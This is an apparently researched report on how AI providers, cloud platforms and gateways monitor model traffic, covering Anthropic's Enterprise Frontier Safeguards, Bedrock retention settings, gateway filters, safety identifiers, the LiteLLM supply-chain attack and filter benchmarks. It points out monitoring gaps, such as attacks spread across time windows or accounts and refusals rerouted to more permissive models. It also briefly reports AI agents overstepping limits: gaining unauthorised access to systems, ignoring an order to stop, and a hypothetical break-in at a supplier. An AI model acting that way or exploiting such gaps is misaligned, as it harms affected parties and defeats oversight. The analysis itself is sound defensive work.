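OpenAI used the dispute to promote an alternative on 19 August, when it previewed Private Safety Processing, the system that gives OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI said that some recent models had required customers to let their AI provider keep sensitive content, and that it wanted to continue offering zero data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic in its headline. The next day, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let enterprise customers hold the required data themselves.

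Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, alongside Fable 5.1. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including Mastercard, Visa and KPMG, and with an industry group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that these were large buyers who chose to take part, so their approval does not show what the wider market thinks.

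Customers who keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts can also encrypt it with their own keys and decide who may open it. The automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons capabilities, and for signs of stolen customer credentials. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a company can choose one without the others. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer's cloud provider bills for storing and moving the data.

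Anthropic describes this as the privacy of zero data retention. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) had already objected to that description when the plan leaked in August, because a copy of every prompt would still exist. The objection is fair, since EFS leaves an archive that a hacker could steal or a court could demand, even though the customer guards it. This may be a small addition for a bank that already stores its employees' emails, but it could be a serious problem for a company that promised its clients it would keep nothing.

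EFS was still a plan in September. Anthropic released it as a public beta on 23 November, the day *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) was published. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the fullest account. When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can collect from its own cloud storage or send to the software it uses to track other security alerts. The Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, so an investigator has to look these up in the customer's stored records.

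The beta covered Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own platform, but not yet Microsoft Foundry. On Bedrock, AWS runs the safeguards and the data never leaves AWS's environment. The security chief of Wells Fargo, one of the customers, had described the plan differently in September, saying that the bank would keep its data while "Anthropic operates the detection". That may be true for customers who buy directly from Anthropic.

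Only eligible organisations could join the beta, although Anthropic called it "public". Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that submitting its request form does not guarantee access. Smaller buyers may not have this option at all. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported in September that the June rule would continue for subscribers outside the enterprise plans.

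### Who keeps Fable's traffic on Bedrock

AWS also changed its rules when it introduced Fable 5.1 in September, replacing the sharing requirement with a new setting called "aws_review". Under this setting, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its own staff, not Anthropic's, carry out any human review. By late November, AWS's *Data retention* applied this setting to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and called the June setting "legacy". Customers who had turned on sharing could leave it on without AWS sending their content to a developer. AWS says it does not share content "today", which leaves open whether Anthropic received any prompts in June.

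From least to most permissive, the settings are no retention, the model's default, review by AWS, and the old sharing mode. Fable works only with the last two. A project's setting overrides the account's setting, so a bank could forbid retention across its account but allow it for a single project that uses Fable. If that project also used Claude Opus 4.8, AWS would keep nothing from Opus, because that model does not require retention.

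The bank can also adopt an organisation-wide policy that stops its developers from allowing retention or review. A central security team that knows the retention setting exists therefore has firmer control over retention on Bedrock than over guardrails on Foundry, where a developer can replace a model's guardrail with a weaker one in a single request.

AWS explains who sees the retained data in its abuse-detection rules. The edition for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, a separate AWS cloud for European customers, covers Fable 5 and 5.1. Under this edition, AWS analyses all stored traffic automatically, its staff may review what the classifiers flag, and it gives none of the retained material to the developer. AWS cautions that services may vary by region, but it also stores and reviews the data under the main edition of *Data retention*, so storage and review by AWS are not limited to the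 sovereign cloud.

AWS treats OpenAI's models differently. It keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, again for up to 30 days, and describes only automated analysis of it. Eligible customers can ask AWS to keep nothing. OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download, are exempt from the rule. AWS says it carries out human review only where a model's developer requires it.

The difference matters most for attacks that consist of many harmless-looking requests. If no request to an OpenAI model triggers the classifier, AWS stores nothing and has no record to search when a pattern emerges later. With Fable, AWS can search up to 30 days of traffic, but this requires storing every customer's traffic, including that of customers who have done nothing wrong.

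The following table compares the arrangements. It leaves out images of child sexual abuse, which AWS may store and report under separate rules.

| Arrangement | What is stored | Who may read flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| Fable on Bedrock, standard terms | All traffic, by AWS, for up to 30 days | AWS staff |
| Fable on Bedrock, interim exemption | Nothing | Nobody |
| Fable on Bedrock with EFS | Traffic for monitoring, in the customer's own cloud storage | The customer's staff |
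| Fable on Claude Platform on AWS, standard terms | All traffic, by Anthropic, for 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, by AWS, for up to 30 days | AWS describes only automated analysis |

Claude Platform on AWS is easy to confuse with Bedrock because customers buy both through AWS, but Anthropic runs Claude Platform and handles its retained data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the later version of its June page, still says that data from Bedrock stays in AWS. AWS now agrees, which resolves the contradiction Farris noticed.

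The interim exemption covers customers eligible for EFS. According to the sovereign cloud edition of AWS's rules, it lasts until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep all of their Fable traffic for up to 30 days. AWS seems to have written this edition before the November beta, because it describes customer-owned storage as a plan and does not mention Fable 5.2. Customers who got EFS access on the day of the beta had just over five weeks to set it up before 31 December. Anthropic says only that the exemption lasts for "a limited time", so customers in other AWS regions would need to ask AWS whether the December date applies there.

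Anthropic's Covered Models policy and AWS's rules are consistent if Anthropic sets the requirement and each platform carries it out. Anthropic added Fable 5.2 to the policy on 9 November, and AWS's main documentation now lists it. The remaining mismatch is that Anthropic requires platforms to keep data for at least 30 days, while AWS promises to keep it for up to 30 days, so only keeping it for exactly 30 days satisfies both.

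European customers' retained data may also be stored outside their country. Bedrock has an option called cross-region inference, which can send a request to another region that has spare capacity. AWS then stores the retained data in the region that processed the request.

### The case for monitoring and the case for confidentiality

Pogorelec cites an example from Anthropic's September threat report of the kind of misuse that stored data is meant to reveal. In an operation against about 50 organisations, an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A filter that checked only one of these tasks might have classified it as routine system administration.

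Stored data can also reveal problems that no human intended. Anthropic reported in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues to act after its user tells it to stop. A check on a single request may miss this, because the agent's action can look reasonable without the earlier instruction.

OpenAI's position makes the case for monitoring more convincing. OpenAI was competing for customers who disliked Anthropic's rule, so it had a commercial reason to say that developers could protect their models without storing any data. But it agreed that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, and proposed a different way to examine them. The companies disagree more about who should be able to read the data than about whether monitoring needs it.

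The length of the retention period has weaker support. As Help Net Security notes, Anthropic argues for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" but does not show that this has to be 30 days. It also has not disclosed the length of the rolling window in EFS. If the window were a week, an attacker could keep the parts of an attack out of the same window by sending one every ten days. Anthropic's announcement gives no figures for how many attacks the stored Fable traffic had revealed, so customers can't weigh the benefit against what they give up.

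A company can argue for confidentiality without distrusting Anthropic. Many regulated companies already monitor their own staff, and Help Net Security concluded that they objected only to outsiders doing the review.

This is why AWS's change in September solved only part of the problem. It restored Bedrock's neutrality, because Anthropic no longer had a claim to see the data, but AWS employees are also outsiders to a law firm. AWS publishes a sample policy for organisations that accept automated retention but can't permit human review, but organisations that adopt it lose access to Fable. EFS is the only lasting arrangement on Bedrock that keeps both the monitoring and the confidentiality, because the customer does the reviewing.

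### When the alert goes to the customer

If a criminal has stolen a bank's access key, the bank has every reason to act on the alert. Help Net Security warned security teams that "the alert queue is now yours to staff", and the main risk in this case is that nobody reads the alert in time, for example if it arrives on a Friday night and goes unread until Monday.

The arrangement is less reliable when the harm falls on someone else. Suppose a company learns from a Safety Case that its AI agent broke into a supplier's database while trying to finish a task. The company has good reasons to correct the agent, but also an incentive to keep quiet, because telling the supplier could lead to a lawsuit. Under the standard terms, an AWS reviewer, who works for neither company, might have opened the same records.

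If the customer's own managers are behind the misuse, the alert may help them by showing which of their activities the system can detect. Anthropic reduces this risk by choosing which customers are eligible. A large bank under constant supervision is unlikely to be a cover for a hacking group, but one of its departments could still misuse the model with the knowledge of the people who handle the alerts.

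Anthropic keeps some power over these customers. Its real-time classifiers and usage policy still apply under the interim exemption, and it can withdraw the exemption in response to misuse. Its contract also lets it question a customer. But to use these powers, it needs some sign that something is wrong. OpenAI designed its system to send one. Anthropic's announcement describes flags that go directly to the customer, without explaining what Anthropic or AWS learns from them. For direct customers with zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its policy. If AWS does the same on Bedrock, AWS could notice an account with an unusual number of alerts even though its staff cannot read the prompts.

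Developers also lose a source of information about new attacks. Anthropic introduced the June rule partly to catch new jailbreaks that got past its classifiers. Pogorelec reports that under EFS, nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations, and neither company uses them to train classifiers. If an attacker finds a new jailbreak at one bank, the developer may not see the wording unless the bank shares it. It is also unclear whether the automated systems compare data across customers. If they don't, an attacker who spreads the work over ten companies could look harmless at each one.

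Choosing who should receive the alert is even harder when the customer is itself an integrator. Anthropic offered the interim exemption to eligible companies for their own internal applications. It also said that some products built on Claude could extend the exemption to their business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic, and that it was working to support such products under EFS. For example, a law firm might use Claude through a legal software company that buys it on Bedrock. Sending the alert to the software company would reveal something about the firm's confidential work to an outsider. But if the alert goes to the law firm, the software company may not know that a user is putting the company's access to Claude at risk.

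## Gateway services that filter traffic to many models

A company that uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can set up separate safeguards for each, or send every request through one gateway and check it there. Gateways vary a lot in what they check. Cloudflare's AI Gateway includes a classifier for harmful content. OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models through one account, mostly offers filters for personal data and for prompt injection, which is text meant to make a model ignore its instructions. LiteLLM is open-source gateway software that companies can run on their own servers and connect to other firms' filters.

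### What each gateway checks

Cloudflare uses Llama Guard 3 8B, a publicly available classifier from Meta. It sorts text into 13 categories, according to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*. These include violent crimes, hate and self-harm, but also defamation, elections and "specialized advice". Customers can set each category separately for prompts and answers. A flagged prompt still reaches the model, but the gateway records it. A smaller model checks for prompt injection.

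This filter uses Llama Guard, which supports eight languages but not Chinese, Japanese or Arabic. The gateway checks the text of a response, including the web addresses of any generated images, but not the images themselves, so a company that runs an image generator has to rely mainly on the check on prompts. The filter typically adds about half a second to a request, several times Microsoft's estimate for one of its own checks.

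OpenRouter's filters check prompts but not answers. OpenRouter looks for prompt injection by comparing messages with a list of known patterns, and calls this "a filter, not a security boundary". It also uses patterns to find personal data with a fixed format, such as email addresses and card numbers, and language-analysis software to find names and street addresses. It warns that the software may miss uncommon or non-Western names.

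Customers can have OpenRouter replace personal data with a placeholder or block the whole request that contains it. If OpenRouter blocks a request, it returns a 403 ("forbidden") error with a short explanation to the application and never sends the prompt to the model. According to OpenRouter, a new set of rules has no effect until an administrator assigns it to particular employees or access keys. Each workspace, however, has default rules that cover all its traffic.

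LiteLLM lets customers choose the classifier. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* lists many options, including Microsoft's and Amazon's filters and Presidio, the software that OpenRouter uses to find names. A filter can check the prompt before the model receives it or while the model is working, or it can check the answer. Some filters can also run in a log-only mode, which blocks nothing. A filter runs only when the application requests it, unless an administrator turns it on by default or ties it to an access key.

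Checking a prompt while the model is processing it saves time, but it is a poor way to hide personal data. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* warns that the gateway may send the original text to the model before the filter finishes editing it. If the filter then blocks the request, the company still pays for the model's answer, even though nobody sees it.

The response an application receives after a block depends on the filter. With OpenAI's free moderation classifier, the application gets an error with the code 400 ("bad request") and a score for each category, such as 0.95 for hate in an example from LiteLLM's *OpenAI Moderation*. With a filter from the AI security company Gray Swan, the customer can choose either an error or a notice that replaces the answer and looks like a normal response. In LiteLLM's example of a filter that a company writes itself, a block produces the code 500, which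 normally means that a server has failed, so software that automatically retries after server failures might send the blocked prompt repeatedly.

Using an outside filter also means sharing data with another company. According to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, LiteLLM sends Gray Swan's filter the user's prompts and any tool results along with the model's answer, so that the filter can judge the answer in context. A bank that runs LiteLLM on its own servers to keep control of its data would need to vet Gray Swan as carefully as it vets the model's developer.

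### Holding an answer back or streaming it

Chat applications usually display an answer as the model writes it, because waiting for the whole text feels slow. But a filter is more reliable when it checks the complete answer, since the first lines of a threatening letter may look harmless.

On Cloudflare, whether a streamed answer is checked before the user sees it depends on which of two web addresses the application uses. At the gateway's own address, Cloudflare holds the whole answer, checks it and delivers it in one piece instead of streaming it. At Cloudflare's general address, the user receives the full stream and the check only adds an entry to the log, even if the customer has set the category to "block". Two teams at the same company could therefore have the same settings but different protection. Cloudflare says it plans to support streaming fully.

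With many ready-made filters, including Amazon's, LiteLLM by default holds back the answer until it passes the filter. If a company writes its own filter, the usual check on answers runs after the user has received the whole answer, so it can only record a problem. To block text in time, the company's programmers have to write a separate function that examines each piece as it arrives. They can also have LiteLLM hold back the last few characters of each piece, which helps to catch a card number split between two pieces but is much less useful for content that is harmful only when read as a whole paragraph.

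If OpenAI's systems detect a possible violation by a user, OpenAI may delay that user's answer while it runs further checks, and withhold the answer if it fails them. Other users still get fast responses. This works best when OpenAI can tell an application's users apart.

Streaming also makes a block harder for software to detect. OpenRouter sends the application a success code before the model starts writing, and cannot change it afterward. If the model provider's filter stops the answer partway through, the error arrives inside a response that the application may already have recorded as successful.

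### When the filter fails

When a filter crashes or responds too slowly, the gateway must either block the traffic or let it through unchecked. Azure lets it through. Cloudflare's behavior depends on the customer's settings. If the customer has set at least one category to "block", Cloudflare blocks requests whenever its classifier, Llama Guard, does not respond. If the customer only flags content, requests go through unchecked. A company that blocks even a single category, such as child sexual exploitation, therefore risks an outage in every application behind that gateway if Llama Guard fails.

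Filters that work with LiteLLM have different defaults for handling failures. Gray Swan's lets traffic through if it fails or takes longer than 30 seconds, while the one in LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* stops traffic if LiteLLM cannot reach it. Customers can change either setting. A company that switched from one to the other without checking the default could reverse its policy on failures.

Letting traffic through when a filter fails is riskier if the filter hides personal data, because the company can't recall a prompt once it has sent it. But OpenRouter lets a request through if its check for names and addresses times out. The check takes longer on longer texts, so a long client file, which may contain the most names, seems more likely to go unchecked than a short question. A hospital whose staff depend on an assistant might still prefer this to an outage. LiteLLM records when Gray Swan's filter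 fails to respond, so a company can review those requests later.

### One policy for models with different rules

Cloudflare's *Guardrails* describes the service as a way to enforce safety policies across providers. This gives a company the same minimum protection on every model, but the models' own refusals still differ. Llama Guard's categories may not suit some applications. A bank that blocked "specialized advice" in every application could stop its own financial advisers from getting help from the models.

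LiteLLM's paid version lets customers attach different filters to different models. Its documentation gives the example of a company that runs one model on its own premises and uses another in the cloud, and wants to block personal data from reaching the cloud model but not the on-premises one. Separate rules for each model can be more sensible than a uniform rule, but the company then has more settings to test.

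A filter can also mistake a developer's safety instructions for an attack. Claude Desktop and Cowork, two of Anthropic's applications, send a long system prompt with every request. LiteLLM warns that a strict filter for prompt attacks, such as Amazon's, may block this prompt even when the user's message is harmless. Customers can configure LiteLLM to exclude the system prompt from the check, which prevents these wrongful blocks, but the filter will then no longer detect tampering with it.

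When a customer's own rules conflict, OpenRouter applies the strictest. For example, if one rule replaces card numbers with a placeholder and another blocks requests that contain them, OpenRouter blocks the request. If a customer forbids all storage of prompts, OpenRouter won't send its requests to providers that store them, even those that do so only to prevent abuse.

A gateway can also weaken the effect of a refusal, because it can send the same request to a different model. OpenRouter can do this automatically after a model refuses, if the customer's settings allow it and no part of an answer has reached the application. This is useful when the refusal was a mistake, but it also means the user may get an answer that only the most permissive model on the customer's list would give. The fallback for Fable 5 on Bedrock was another Claude model with Anthropic's safeguards, while on OpenRouter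 the next model can come from a developer with different rules.

A company can limit this problem by putting its own filter in front of all the models, so that a blocked prompt reaches none of them. How well this works depends on how much the filter misses.

### Telling one user from another

A gateway or an application can send requests from thousands of people through one account. If one person asks for help with a biological weapon, the model's developer may be able to see the request but not who sent it. The developer then has to choose between tolerating the misuse and cutting off everyone who uses the account.

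OpenAI's solution is the safety identifier, a fixed code for each user that the application attaches to that user's requests. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends creating the code by hashing a username or email address, which produces a string that is hard to convert back. The code does not make the user fully anonymous, because anyone who knows the email address and the hashing method can produce the same code. OpenAI recommends identifiers for products that individuals use but does not require them.

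The identifier matters most when OpenAI restricts access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that if a company sends no identifiers and its traffic looks suspicious enough, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw the model from the whole company. If the company does send them, OpenAI may instead withdraw the model from the individual user, after human review and warnings. For risky biology or chemistry requests, OpenAI can block an identifier completely. Even a company that sends identifiers can lose its own access if its users repeatedly break the rules, so it keeps some of the responsibility.

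A block on one identifier also depends on the company's cooperation. OpenAI tells companies to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, which would normally come with new identifiers. OpenAI also says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. If it wrongly blocks a chemistry student, the company could restore access by issuing the student a new identifier, but a careless company could let a real abuser back in the same way.

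This works only if gateways pass on the user identifier. OpenRouter accepts one from the customer's application and, when a model's provider requires a user identity, uses it to generate a hashed code, so the provider never receives the original. If the application doesn't send one, all of that customer's requests share one identity, and a block triggered by one user can affect the customer's whole account. Vercel's gateway also accepts safety identifiers for OpenAI's models.

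Some services have no such field. In *Feature request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer complains that the Live API, which lets people talk to Gemini, cannot separate one user from another, so "one bad end-user puts our whole API key at risk". The developer adds that checking each remark before Google receives it is impractical because the product streams speech in both directions. This is only one developer's account of a product where it is difficult to check speech at the intermediary or to block one person.

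A company using a gateway also needs to know who its users are. Cloudflare groups all usage under one anonymous identifier unless requests carry an identity or the customer adds its own labels. Without either, a bank investigator who received a warning from OpenAI might not be able to tell from the gateway's usage reports which employee caused it.

The format of a request also affects what a model's developer can monitor. OpenAI monitors for misalignment, meaning a model acting against what its users or developers want. OpenAI says this monitoring covers supported models when requests use its newer Responses format, but not the older Chat Completions format, although other safety checks still apply. OpenRouter and LiteLLM both accept the older format, so a company that uses it would not get the misalignment monitoring if its gateway passed requests on in the same format.

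A gateway can also screen traffic itself, as OpenRouter used to do for some Claude models. Its listing for Claude 2.0 offered a faster "self-moderated" version, in collaboration with Anthropic, in which moderation happened "on the provider's side instead of OpenRouter's". Its listing for Claude 3 Sonnet described the same arrangement. OpenRouter evidently moderated the standard versions, with a check slow enough for customers to notice.

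OpenRouter's error format still covers moderation requested by a model's provider. According to OpenRouter, the error includes the reasons, up to 100 characters of the flagged text and the provider's name. Screening at the gateway can protect a shared account, because fewer harmful requests reach the model's developer from that account. But if the gateway blocks a prompt and tells only the customer, the developer does not learn of the attempt.

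### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

A gateway can also expose its users to attack. On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Their code searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

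The attack probably began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its software for weaknesses before release. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says this exposed an access token, after which the malicious versions of LiteLLM and of another package, telnyx, appeared. LiteLLM was more cautious, saying only that it believed the attack was linked to Trivy.

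*LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads of the malicious versions in 46 minutes. Hnyk also found that 2,337 other packages depended on LiteLLM and that 88% of them did not exclude the malicious versions. A programmer could therefore have installed the malware without choosing LiteLLM. There were probably fewer victims than downloads, because automated systems often download the same package many times.

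A gateway is an attractive target because it holds the keys to many services. Central authentication, as at Lombard Odier, is normally good for security, but anyone who breaks into the gateway may get all the keys. LiteLLM's sample settings read the OpenAI and Anthropic keys from environment variables, where programs commonly keep secrets and where the malware searched.

The incident is weaker evidence about the filters themselves. LiteLLM reported stolen credentials but did not report that the attackers had read prompts or switched off any checks. However, the attackers had put malicious code into the part of LiteLLM that runs the gateway. Code there could in principle do both, since every prompt and answer passes through the gateway.

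The malicious versions did not affect customers who used LiteLLM's cloud service or its official Docker image, which packages the software with everything it needs. Docker users were protected because the image fixes the exact version of each component. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the malicious versions to replace all the secrets on the affected computers. It stopped new releases until 30 March, when it published a clean version through a new process with more isolation and stricter checks. It also began signing its Docker images so that customers can check where they came from.

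### Unauthorised resale

Stolen keys can end up with people who sell access to a model without the developer's permission. Other unauthorised sellers open their own accounts and share them among their customers. To the developer, both kinds of seller can look like an ordinary customer with a busy account, as can an authorised gateway that sends no user identifiers.

Reselling access through shared accounts makes abuse monitoring less reliable. If 200 strangers share an account, their unrelated requests can hide a series of steps by one person, and the developer may not be able to tell which requests belong together. A person who buys access from several sellers can also spread the work over several accounts. Comparing an account's traffic with its past behaviour helps when a thief takes over a bank's API key, but an account opened for resale has no normal behaviour to compare with.

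Blocking the account does not solve the problem either, because the seller may open another and the buyer who caused the block can go to a different seller. If the key was stolen, the warning goes to the company that owns the account, which may lose access because of something none of its employees did. OpenAI advises customers to revoke a key promptly if they suspect someone else has it.

Safety identifiers are little help against unauthorised sellers, because the developer relies on the seller to supply them and the seller can leave them out or invent them. An authorised gateway could lose its contract for doing this, and it can usually trace a request to one of its customers, so the developer can ask it about a request. People who buy from an unauthorised seller also take a risk, since the seller can read every prompt and has promised the developer nothing about how it will handle the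 data.

Developers can make resale harder by limiting where an API key works. For GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, OpenAI requires customers to list the network addresses they will send requests from. Someone who steals only the key should then be unable to use it from another address. The restriction is less effective against a customer who resells access through its own servers, because those requests come from an approved address.

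## How much added filters catch and how much they wrongly block

Published tests differ widely on how much harmful text an added filter misses and how much harmless text it wrongly blocks. OpenAI's free moderation classifier caught 12% of the harmful conversations in one test and 46% of the harmful medical questions in another. Versions of Meta's Llama Guard caught between 43% and 99%. Much of this variation comes from the text the testers chose and what they counted as harmful. Even a filter with a high score may add little protection if the model behind it already refuses the same requests.

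### Filters tested on real chatbot failures

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 68 real conversations in which a chatbot harmed the company that ran it, usually by damaging its reputation. In one, Microsoft's chatbot Tay denied the Holocaust. The researchers, who work for the AI testing company Giskard, rewrote the chatbot's replies to make a harmless version of each conversation, then ran ten moderation systems and three general-purpose models on both sets. The table gives some of the results.

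| System | Harmful conversations caught (of 68) | Harmless versions flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety, with jailbreak check | 33 | 1 |
| Llama Guard, with jailbreak check | 29 | 12 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-4o, with instructions | 61 | 5 |

The paper's own false-alarm percentages differ from these counts because they divide by the number of conversations flagged, not by the 68 harmless ones.

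OpenAI's filter missed most of the failures and Azure's missed about half, but they almost never flagged anything harmless. LLM Guard, which combines several detectors, caught three-quarters of the failures but also flagged half of the harmless conversations. More than a third of the incidents involved false information, which a filter for hate or violence cannot check, so the results understate how well some filters do their intended job. GPT-4o did best, but the testers had given it a list of hazards drawn from these same incidents. The testers also warn that 68 conversations are too few for a quantitative benchmark.

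In *Safety-Flag* (2026), by contrast, four dedicated filters all had lower false-alarm rates than the general-purpose models, which averaged 33%. The general-purpose models included small open ones such as Llama 3.1 8B, which may explain why they did worse than GPT-4o. Among the dedicated filters, Llama Guard 3 still missed 34.5% of harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

Small differences between filters' scores may come from errors in the test's labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that one filter's measured miss rate on an English benchmark fell from 9.5% to 3.1% after the labels were cleaned up, with no change to the filter. The figures come from the filter's developers, who had an interest in finding mistakes in the labels, but even an impartial clean-up could change how filters rank.

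### Medical, legal, code and non-English text

Professional text is difficult for filters because harmless questions often contain alarming words. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four filters on 1,000 harmless clinical questions and 1,100 harmful medical queries, on subjects such as poisoning and overdose. About 40% of the harmful queries imitated professional or forensic questions. A small version of Llama Guard 3 blocked 1,085 harmful queries and 74 harmless ones, while OpenAI's filter blocked 506 harmful queries and 2 harmless ones. (Elsewhere the paper gives slightly lower counts of blocked harmless questions, including 64 for Llama Guard.) Llama Guard wrongly blocked a question about which sedative doses slow breathing in intensive care and how clinicians can prevent this.

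*Poly-Guard* (2025) measured how often filters flagged harmless queries related to the EU AI Act. The rate for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails averaged 28% across 27 sets of queries and ranged from zero to 94%. Azure's filter averaged 0.2%. But Azure's four harm categories have little to do with legal compliance, so its filter would probably pass most legal text, harmful or not, and the low rate doesn't make it the better filter for a law firm.

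Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that filters on several AI platforms commonly mistook code review requests for attacks.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) compared filters in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Fluent speakers corrected machine translations of existing test items, and native speakers wrote new prompts about local subjects. The researchers scored each filter from 0 to 100 on how well it separated harmful from harmless text across all possible thresholds, so the scores are not catch rates. On general prompts, Azure's score fell from 80.0 in English to 74.5 in the Southeast Asian languages, and OpenAI's fell from 88.0 to 78.3. Llama Guard 3 8B, which Cloudflare uses in its gateway, scored higher, at 93.9 and 90.4. The filters did worst in Burmese and Tamil.

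Subject matter affected scores more than language did. When prompts asked for content that encouraged people to break local taboos, Azure scored only 37.6 in English and 30.2 in the regional languages, so translating every prompt into English would not solve the problem. The scores may be low partly because of the mix of prompts, since this kind of score tends to fall when a smaller share of the items is harmful. The human annotators also disagreed more about these cases.

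Filters can also wrongly block more text in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes training data designed to keep a filter from learning to treat non-Latin script alone as a sign that text is unsafe.

### What a filter adds to the model's own refusals

These tests mostly measured filters on their own, but an intermediary's customers use a filter and a model together. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured the combination. The researchers work for Microsoft and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. They sent 1,250 human-written English prompts to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with outside filtering switched off, and people labelled both the prompts and the answers.

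Of the 1,250 prompts, 618 were harmful, but the models gave harmless answers to 581 of these (94%). They gave 46 harmful answers in all, including 9 to harmless prompts. The researchers worked out which conversations Azure's filter would have blocked at its medium threshold. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| What the filter checks | Harmful answers shown | Harmless prompts that end in a block (of 632) |
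|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 | 0 |
| Prompts only | 16 | 41 |
| Answers only | 30 | 26 |
| Prompts and answers | 12 | 65 |

Checking both prompts and answers, which is Azure's default for OpenAI's models, stopped the largest number of harmful answers but also blocked the largest number of harmless prompts. Some of the blocks in the last column may have been justified, because a harmless prompt can still lead to a harmful answer.

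The prompt check blocked half of all conversations, and the models would have handled most of the blocked ones safely. With a check on answers alone, 86% of conversations ended in a safe and relevant reply, compared with 48% with a check on prompts alone. A refusal counted as relevant if it addressed what the user had asked.

A company can also rewrite flagged answers instead of blocking them. Hu and colleagues had a small model rewrite the 120 answers that the filter flagged. Of these, 117 then passed the filter, and human reviewers rated all 117 safe and relevant. The 30 harmful answers that the filter had missed still reached the user. Some rewritten answers about self-harm also left out crisis-line information that the originals had included.

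The medical study allows a similar comparison with weaker models. OpenAI's filter blocked 46% of the harmful queries. If the models had been equally likely to give unsafe answers to the queries the filter caught and those it missed, the filter would also have cut their unsafe answers by 46%. The table compares this expected reduction with what Li and colleagues found.

| Model | Unsafe answers without the filter | Expected with the filter | Measured with the filter |
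|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 11.2% | 18.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.9% | 21.0% | 22.9% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 61.8% | 33.4% | 34.0% |

For Llama 3.1, the filter blocked almost half of the queries without measurably reducing unsafe answers. The model was already refusing the queries that the filter caught, and the ones it failed to refuse also got past the filter. OpenBioLLM refused much less, so the filter reduced its unsafe answers by almost as much as the catch rate would suggest. An AI model judged the answers and agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample. Its possible errors make the Llama 3.1 result the least certain, because that result rests on fewer than 20 unsafe answers.

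A filter can still be valuable for a strong model that has a specific weakness. Without a filter, xAI's Grok 4.3 gave unsafe answers to 8.7% of the queries overall, but to 75.5% of those about chemical and biological weapons disguised as medical questions. That category accounted for most of its unsafe answers, so a filter for that category alone could have prevented many of them.

### The arithmetic of two filters

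In this example, which uses invented rates, a company runs two filters, and either can block a request. Filter A wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests and misses 20% of harmful ones. Filter B wrongly blocks 3% and misses 30%. The 2% rate is realistic for some filters. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83%.

Suppose first that the filters' errors are independent, so a mistake by A doesn't change the chance that B makes one too. A harmless request has to pass both filters, which has a probability of 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.9506, so the pair wrongly blocks 4.94% of harmless requests. A harmful request gets through only if both filters miss it, which has a probability of 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6%.

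For any number of filters with wrongful-block rates f₁, f₂, … fₙ and miss rates m₁, m₂, … mₙ, the combined rates are

F = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

M = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

These formulas can be badly wrong if the errors are not independent. If B misses everything that A misses, the pair still misses 20%, the same as A alone. However much the errors overlap, M is at most the lowest individual miss rate, and F is between the highest individual wrongful-block rate and the sum of those rates.

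For two filters, a correlation φ (phi) between their misses gives the exact result:

M = m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

A φ of zero is the independent case. In the example, φ reaches about 0.76 when the misses overlap as much as possible. It can't reach 1 because B misses more than A. A negative φ means each filter tends to catch what the other misses, so the pair does better than the independent formula predicts.

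### Why filters miss the same things

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap for checks on AI agents. The test included 560 actions that the checks should stop. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The others were "AI judges", language models that read the action and give a verdict.

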